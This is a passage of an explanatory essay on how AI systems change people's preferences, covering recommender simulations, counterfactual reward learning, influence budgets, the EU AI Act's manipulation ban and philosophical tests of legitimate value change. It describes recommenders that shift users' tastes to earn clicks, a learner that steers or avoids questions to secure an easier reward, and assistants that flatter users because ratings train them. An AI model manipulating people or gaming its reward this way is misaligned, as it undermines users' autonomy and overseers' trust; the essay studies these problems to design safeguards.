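In the ice-cream game, the three methods give the same result because the person never moves unless pushed. If the person were about to walk on anyway, a fixed-state agent would still set off on the long route, while an agent using either of the other methods could wait a moment and take the short one. Similarly, if Mara were already tiring of night shifts, a fixed-state assistant would plan her year as though she would like them just as much in December.

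All three methods remove the control incentive even when the estimate is wrong, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does. This is a strength because a path that nobody lived is hard to estimate. A bad forecast of Mara's year would make the assistant less helpful but wouldn't give it a reason to change her.

The method cannot prevent accidental change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part of the world to be "stable", meaning that a system with no reason to interfere with it is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in exactly the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences pulling in many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. Derek's preferences are clearly not stable, since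 he ended up hating poetry even though his assistant never had a reason to make him hate it.

### A recommender with nothing to gain from changing its users

They tested the idea in an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the kinds of article they are shown. A population of small neural networks learns to predict the clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful.

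This last step rewards networks for changing people. A network that has made its users' tastes more predictable gets more clicks and therefore more copies. The researchers replaced the score used for selection with a path-specific one, which counted clicks as if preferences had followed their default course. They left loyalty out of the delicate part because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service.

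The experiments tested all three estimates of the default. The fixed state kept preferences at their starting values, the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the policy baseline simulated random recommendations. Over 100 runs, each method slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and loyalty grew at much the same rate. Training took less than 15 per cent longer.

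An older remedy, which moves the networks between different groups of users, did worse. It reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

Drift slowed under the path-specific objectives but didn't stop. Even random recommendations shifted preferences, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. Removing the reward for changing people removed only the part of the drift that came from selection. The rest came from recommending things at all, so changing the incentive would not remove it.

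### What closeness costs in engagement

Carroll and colleagues (2022) put the baseline into the reward. They wanted a method that a real platform could use, so they assumed that the designers would see only the lists of items shown and what people picked from them.

The researchers generated 10,000 such histories, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 of them to train a neural network. The network takes a user's history and estimates that person's next preferences. The choice model described earlier uses the estimate to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network to improve that prediction. To simulate how a new recommender would affect someone, they had it choose the next list, sampled a pick from the predicted choices, added that pick to the history and repeated the process.

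The penalty depends on how much users enjoy what they pick. At each step it takes the score of the chosen item by the user's present preferences and subtracts the score the same item would get by baseline preferences. The baselines were the two described earlier, users' starting preferences and random recommendations. With everything weighted equally, the objective amounts to the sum of three scores:

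score by present preferences + score by starting preferences + score by random-recommendation preferences

The users were computer simulations whose tastes could move around a circle. All started in about the same place. They were designed to be more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on these users.

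| Recommender | Engagement (present preferences) | By starting preferences | By random-recommendation preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender's engagement fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, but its score by the random-recommendation baseline rose from −1.09 to 4.57. The gap between what users enjoyed and what they would have enjoyed after random recommendations fell from 8.58 points to 0.71. A company would notice the lost engagement, since even the short-sighted recommender without a penalty got more.

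The improvement is partly built in, because the recommender was rewarded for raising the same scores that the researchers then reported. The experiment shows that a recommender can get close to the baseline without losing most of its engagement, but not whether the users were better off. Under the random baseline, users still drifted towards one of the two predictable regions, while the recommenders without a penalty pushed them towards the other.

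The penalised recommender also overshot, showing people things that would have suited their earlier selves better. Its choices scored 6.21 by users' starting preferences and only 5.28 by their present ones. The formula encourages this because it subtracts one score from the other rather than penalising a gap in either direction, and because it gives two thirds of the total weight to preferences that users may no longer have.

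A real platform would have to train on a learned model of its users. When the researchers did this and tested the results on the true simulated users, the penalty lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the random-baseline score from −1.83 to 4.43, nearly as good a result as training on the true users. The learned model was much less reliable for evaluation. Under it, the unpenalised recommender's random-baseline score was 1.48 instead of the true −1.83, while the penalised recommender's was almost exactly right at 4.41. The ranking was still correct, but a company that investigated only negative scores would have passed the unpenalised recommender, which was manipulating its users.

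### The letter that would have been in the envelope

All these methods need someone to model how preferences change. A related proposal concerns systems that learn their goals by asking people questions while the systems are running. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such a system may gain by steering people's answers towards goals that are easier to achieve.

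If we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what was written. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that reward itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write a reward and put it in the envelope, but that reward is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

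In general, the designer picks a default policy π and lets it determine what the system would have learned:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Here *h* is a possible history of actions and observations, μ is the environment, and ρ is the original way of learning a reward function *R* from a history. The new learning process, η_π, depends on what the default policy would have led to in that environment. The system's actual actions can reveal that outcome but can't change it.

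In a small grid world, a simulated child has to find out whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, by walking to one parent and asking. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy the child goes to the mother, so her answer counts as the right one. The table gives rewards by that standard.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
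|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer but walks over to ask her anyway, because only an answer it has heard counts. In the second, it avoids both parents because it can earn very little once it hears "doctor". It stays officially undecided and takes the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

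The 5.0 in the last row depends on the designers' choice of default. If they had made the father the default, the ordinary learner would have been right to ask him. The experiment shows that counterfactual learning prevents the learner from choosing its own goal, but not that the mother is the right person to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues also show why it isn't enough to stop a system from changing the probability of each goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but it can now get the reward by losing on purpose. The rule that forbids any departure from the baseline has the same weakness, because it too compares only probabilities.

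Under counterfactual learning, people lose some of their ability to correct the system. The paper concedes that a process people can modify while it runs can almost certainly be manipulated, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If Mara's assistant served only the wishes she would have had without it, it would treat her complaints in December only as evidence about those wishes. The assistant would gain nothing by changing her mind, but it might also have no reason to listen when she changes it herself.

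### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence and ration it. They set two limits on Δ_θ(t), the distance from a reference policy introduced earlier:

Σ_t Δ_θ(t) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

*B* is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a cap that applies throughout. When both are zero, the proposal is close to the ban on any departure, except that it compares averages.

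In the earlier example of Joe, the smoker, the AI that helped him quit kept his craving below the baseline by 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points over eight weeks, a total of 17. The tobacco company's chatbot kept it above the baseline, by an amount that grew from 1 point in the first week to 8 in the last, a total of 36. A budget of 20 with a cap of 3 would permit the help and stop the chatbot. But these limits apply to the size of a change regardless of its direction, so they would also permit a subtler chatbot that held his craving 2 points above the baseline for all eight weeks, a total of 16.

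An assistant that gained from persuading Mara would also have a reason to wait until December, because a shift uses up the budget for as long as it lasts. Moving her by 3 points in the first week of the year would use 156 points by the end, while the same shift made four weeks before the end would use 12. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to slow change down, but as written it caps how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could use up the whole allowance in a single conversation. To limit the speed, designers would have to cap the increase in Δ_θ from one step to the next.

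The influence budget is a formal sketch that Kanwal and Tran have not tested, and none of the experiments described above involved a language model. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods to their eight objectives, and the usual methods for language models resemble objectives that contain no baseline. For example, raters who judge a finished reply apply the preferences they have after reading it, so flattery or persuasion can earn higher ratings. To use a baseline instead, a developer would need to forecast how someone like Mara develops over a year of open-ended conversation, which is far harder than predicting clicks on ten types of article.

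### Nobody does better than the baseline

Even with a perfect forecast, these objectives limit how far an AI can help people improve their preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that scoring by the baseline and forbidding departures from it both sacrifice the chance for an AI to help people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway. The veto rule allows improvement only when every reachable self agrees to it. All three rules leave Diana on the couch, and none would reliably let a tutor give a bored pupil a taste for algebra or a therapy chatbot help someone out of a way of thinking that he now defends.

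Training toward the baseline most harms people with the worst baselines. If Mara would have spent a contented year on her ward, an assistant that keeps her there does little harm. The gambler mentioned earlier is worse off. The assistant might give little weight even to his request for help to stop if he would have dropped the idea within a week on his own.

Designers can choose a more ambitious baseline, as Kanwal and Tran do when they suggest a human tutor for education. But this replaces a forecast of what would have happened without the AI with a judgment that pupils ought to come to like algebra, and that judgment needs its own defence.

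Carroll and colleagues see no way for designers to avoid choosing between two options. Designers can limit the system to help that every version of a person would welcome, and accept that it will often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. When doing nothing is the only policy that every version would welcome, the researchers suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

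## Standards that do not depend on the individual's own counterfactual

Designers can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable without first working out what a particular person would have wanted without the AI. Legislators often ask how a technique would affect a typical person. Some philosophers ask instead how someone came to want what they want. Both questions are easier to investigate than what that particular person would have wanted, but each involves counterfactuals of its own.

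### A decision they would not otherwise have taken

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and bans a short list of practices outright. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
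2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

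It must also be plausible that the technique causes the distortion and that the distortion causes the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The third condition contains a counterfactual, but the Commission doesn't expect authorities to prove what somebody would have done. It takes its approach from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under the Directive, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. Under the AI Act, too, the effects need not have happened yet if there is good evidence that the technique can produce them.

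Suppose Mara's assistant had given her false survival rates for new companies. An authority would have to show that such figures were likely to lead a typical nurse in her position to resign and, as a result, lose her savings. It would not have to show how Mara's own year would have gone without them. The trial of a thousand nurses described earlier would be useful evidence, even though nobody could tell which of them had changed their minds.

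The guidelines are less clear about what "otherwise" means. In one passage, the Commission compares people's decisions with those they would have made if nobody had used the manipulative technique on them. In another, about deceptive chatbots, it considers how they would have behaved without interacting with the system. For Mara, the first comparison is with an honest version of the same assistant, and the second is with no assistant at all. If the honest version would also have talked her into starting a company, the assistant changed her decision, but its false figures made no difference. The Act's wording favours the first comparison because it requires the technique to cause the impairment. This comparison is also more practical, since a company can build and test an honest version of its product.

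### The average person

In EU law, the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Courts use their own judgement to decide how this consumer would typically react. The Commission stresses that the test is not statistical, so no authority has to show that a certain percentage of customers fell for a practice.

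The average consumer test therefore combines a forecast of how people behave with a view of how careful they ought to be, which makes it partly a moral baseline of the kind discussed earlier. A court can expect a reasonable person to read some of the small print even if most people skip it, so the average consumer differs from the average of a sample. In 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU moved the test a little closer to how people actually behave by ruling in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

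Under the AI Act, authorities are supposed to consider the average member of the group that a system targets. This works less well when the target is one person. An assistant that knows about Mara's mother could write a message that would move Mara but not the average nurse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a legal scholar's argument that reasonable-person tests fail when marketing targets a specific individual at a specific time of day. A company that personalises everything may also produce so many versions that it can't monitor them all or retrieve them when an authority asks.

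The general standard helps less as the influence becomes more personal, and the Commission anticipated this. Where manipulation is very personalised, authorities may examine the case from the individual's own perspective and ask whether the system was capable of undermining that person's autonomy. They still don't have to prove what she would have wanted, but they do need evidence about her circumstances and weaknesses.

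### Wanting is not yet deciding

The Directive covers consumers' decisions about buying, and the AI Act covers decisions of any kind. Mara's resignation would count as a decision, but the months in which she gradually came to want a company would matter only as steps towards resigning. The Commission does say that impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs. It also recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, and gives the example of a companionship app that makes its users emotionally dependent.

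The requirement that manipulation impair an *informed* decision leaves a larger gap. For the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI's possible effects on one's behaviour. By December, Mara could know all of this and still want something she would never have wanted without the assistant, because it might have changed what she was looking for without impairing her understanding.

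The Commission says the ban also does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because some temporary discomfort is not significant harm. If Joe's AI had worked this way, Article 5(1)(a) would have allowed it even if the change in his craving had been large and covert.

These interpretations have had little testing in practice so far. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them were due to apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states consulted for that report, published in May, saw no need to change the list of bans and pointed out that they had little experience to go on. The Commission judged that the list already covers the most harmful addictive designs and said it would keep watching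 AI companions and mental-support chatbots.

EU legislators added two bans to Article 5 that summer, one on AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented and one on child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The Act's first enforcement test came in October, over incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

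The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret "otherwise" differently. National authorities do much of the enforcement, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports researchers' concern that it could be uneven. Authorities in different countries might, for example, make different assumptions about how easily the average person is manipulated.

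### Three ways to come to love jazz

The other approach judges the process that produced a preference. In her online essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change's legitimacy by how it came about, regardless of whether the new value is good.

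Ammann's examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves jazz. He is bored but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender keeps suggesting them, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

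In Ammann's account, the cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult deliberately weakened Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is in between, because Finley never went looking for jazz and used a feed designed to make money, but faced far less pressure than Elsa. Legitimacy can therefore be a matter of degree.

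Mara's chat history can't show whether the assistant changed what she wants, but it is good evidence of how much control she had. An auditor could check whether the assistant dropped the subject of a company when she did, and whether it answered her doubts or just reassured her. The second half of Ammann's principle also counts against some systems that pass a baseline test. If Mara is working her way towards running a company, as Daniel did towards jazz, an assistant that discourages her to keep her near her baseline is preventing a legitimate change.

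Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, to be tested on harder cases such as parenting and education. It seems incomplete for those cases. Few children direct how they learn to like reading, and most can't leave the classroom, but people don't generally see their teachers as comparable to Elsa's cult.

### Looking back at how a wish arose

The philosopher John Christman proposed a more exact test in his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

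- she did not resist its development when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman put less weight on resistance and more on alienation. He asked whether a person who considered how she came to have a desire would feel alienated from it, as if it were not really hers.

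This kind of test also applies to preferences that no AI has influenced. In January Mara wanted a day shift so that she could look after her mother in the evenings. If she thought about why nobody had ever asked her brothers to help, she might feel that this wish had been arranged for her, and her baseline wish would then fail Christman's test. She might also reread a year of conversations with the assistant about the company and feel that they had helped her find out what she wanted, in which case the wish the assistant influenced would pass.

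But Mara has to reflect with a mind that the process has already shaped. After a year of flattery, she might think that this is just how supportive friends talk, and so see nothing wrong with how her wish arose. Christman's second condition is supposed to exclude such cases, but to apply it someone has to decide what inhibits reflection, and Mara's own opinion can't settle that.

### What makes influence manipulative

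Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation came out between the two papers on preference change that supplied most of the earlier definitions. It reviews existing definitions and finds that they depend on four things:

- **Incentives:** whether changing people would raise the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as though it is planning how its actions will affect some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. One proposed test is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.
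- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether they end up worse off.

Harm is the only standard that clearly requires the kind of baseline examined so far. To decide whether people are worse off, Carroll and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, including "natural shifts" in preferences. They concede that this can hide value judgements in technical choices. For example, people might have become more polarised without the system, and someone has to decide what counts as "without the system", as in the debate over algorithmic amplification.

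Manipulation differs from other influence mainly in being covert. For Carroll and colleagues, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. The Commission takes a similar view of consent. In its example, an app that teaches a language by subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it tells users how it works and they then freely agree.

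Covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, however. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire. The AI Act itself also covers techniques that people notice but still can't resist. People can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real plane crashes.

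### Rules that companies write for their own models

Some AI companies publish standards for how their models may influence people. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases it on five values, including human agency, and honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), told models never to steer users to further the models' own agenda.

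In December, Mara's clearest instruction is to draft her resignation letter. If the assistant caused her wish to resign, the instruction is weaker evidence of what she values. A rule against steering would have helped more in the summer, when the wish was still forming, than after she asked for the letter.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is a useful check on deliberate concealment, but a model may not be able to disclose why its training led it to praise business ideas, because it may not know.

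Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, which also tries to identify such influence in real conversations, defines an interaction as disempowering if it reduces people's ability to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements and act in line with their own values. This definition leaves open whether Mara's own values are the ones she held in January or in December, so anyone applying it to her would need an account like Ammann's or Christman's to decide which are authentic.

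### Honest advice to a million nurses, and a nudge that fails

Two invented cases show where these standards disagree with a baseline.

In the first case, a million nurses ask an assistant about their careers. It answers accurately, covers the arguments on both sides and says openly that it thinks more nurses should start companies. The share who want to start one rises from 5 to 8 per cent, an increase of 30,000 people.

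In the second case, a software firm secretly pays for Mara's assistant to put "start a company" at the top of every list of career options. She never notices, and throughout the year she wants exactly what she would have wanted if the lists had been in any other order.

| Standard | Honest advice | Failed nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a baseline | Influence | No influence |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Lawful persuasion | Banned only if likely to distort typical people's decisions and cause significant harm |
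| Ammann | Legitimate change | No change to judge |
| Christman | Autonomous, if the nurses would not resist on reflection | No new desire to judge |
| Carroll and colleagues (2023) | Persuasion, if the nurses assent | Covert, but harmless to Mara |
| Anthropic's disclosure check | Acceptable | Warning sign |

The honest advice meets the process standards, and that seems right for each conversation taken alone. Doctors who advise people to stop smoking also move large numbers of people in the same direction. But judging each conversation separately overlooks the fact that all 30,000 nurses took advice from the same assistant. If it has overestimated the demand for care-home staff, they will all make the same mistake. Friends advising as many nurses would have made different mistakes, some of which would have cancelled out. Hospitals may also lose more staff than they can replace.

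Measuring the size of this effect would require a comparison with a world without the advice. Averages from a trial would be enough, subject to the problems of spillover and of several systems acting together, so no individual nurse's counterfactual is needed. A regulator could therefore approve of every conversation and still have good reason to measure their total effect.

The failed nudge did not change Mara's preferences, so a baseline has nothing to measure. Ammann and Christman also have little to say about it, because their accounts concern changes that happened. The AI Act can cover some failed attempts, because a technique's likely effect is enough, but the order of a list would rarely cause significant harm. The firm still did something wrong, because Mara trusted the assistant to order her options for her benefit and someone had paid for it to do otherwise. That is a reason to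 ban the practice and to check whether it worked on other users, but it does not show that the assistant changed what Mara wants.

### Would she have accepted it if told?

Several of these standards depend on a different counterfactual. Christman asks whether Mara would have resisted if she had paid attention. The Commission says manipulation typically leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. Both counterfactuals keep the assistant and change how much Mara notices or knows.

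The world in which she knows about the assistant's influence is easier to study, because someone can tell her. Researchers could tell a random half of an assistant's users how it influences them. Suppose 30 per cent of nurses without the assistant want a company, compared with 60 per cent of those who use it unaware of its influence. If 55 per cent of the users who know about the influence want one, concealment accounts for only 5 points of the assistant's 30-point effect. If 35 per cent do, concealment accounts for 25 points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly uses shifts in belief to evaluate whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects.

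Such a trial would have to separate the effect of the information from the effect of alarm. A warning that an assistant is trying to influence them may put people off its good advice as well as its tricks, so the fall from 60 per cent could overstate how much the influence relied on secrecy. The researchers would also have to choose what to disclose. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these matters. Mara, for example, may know that her ratings help to train the assistant without realising that this is why it praised her business plan.

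Mara's judgment of the influence also depends on when she learns about it. If someone had told her in January that a year of these conversations would probably leave her wanting to give up nursing, she might have refused to begin. If she first heard it in December, she might be grateful. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If Mara favours the change both times, there is little left to object to. If her answers conflict, someone still has to decide which to believe, as with the two Bobs, but both come from the real Mara rather than a hypothetical one.

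To apply a process standard, we also need to know which process produced the change. Suppose the assistant flattered Mara on some evenings and taught her to read a balance sheet on others. Ammann would probably call the change legitimate if the lessons led her to want a company, and probably not if the flattery did. To find out which did, we would have to ask whether she would have come to want the company without the flattery, which introduces another baseline. The two influences may also have worked only in combination.

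A rule about conduct avoids this. A company can forbid its assistant from flattering users or hiding who is paying for its recommendations, and an auditor can check the logs and the company's contracts for violations without knowing what anyone would otherwise have wanted. The rule would prohibit the failed nudge and allow the honest advice, but the audit would not show how many nurses had changed their minds.
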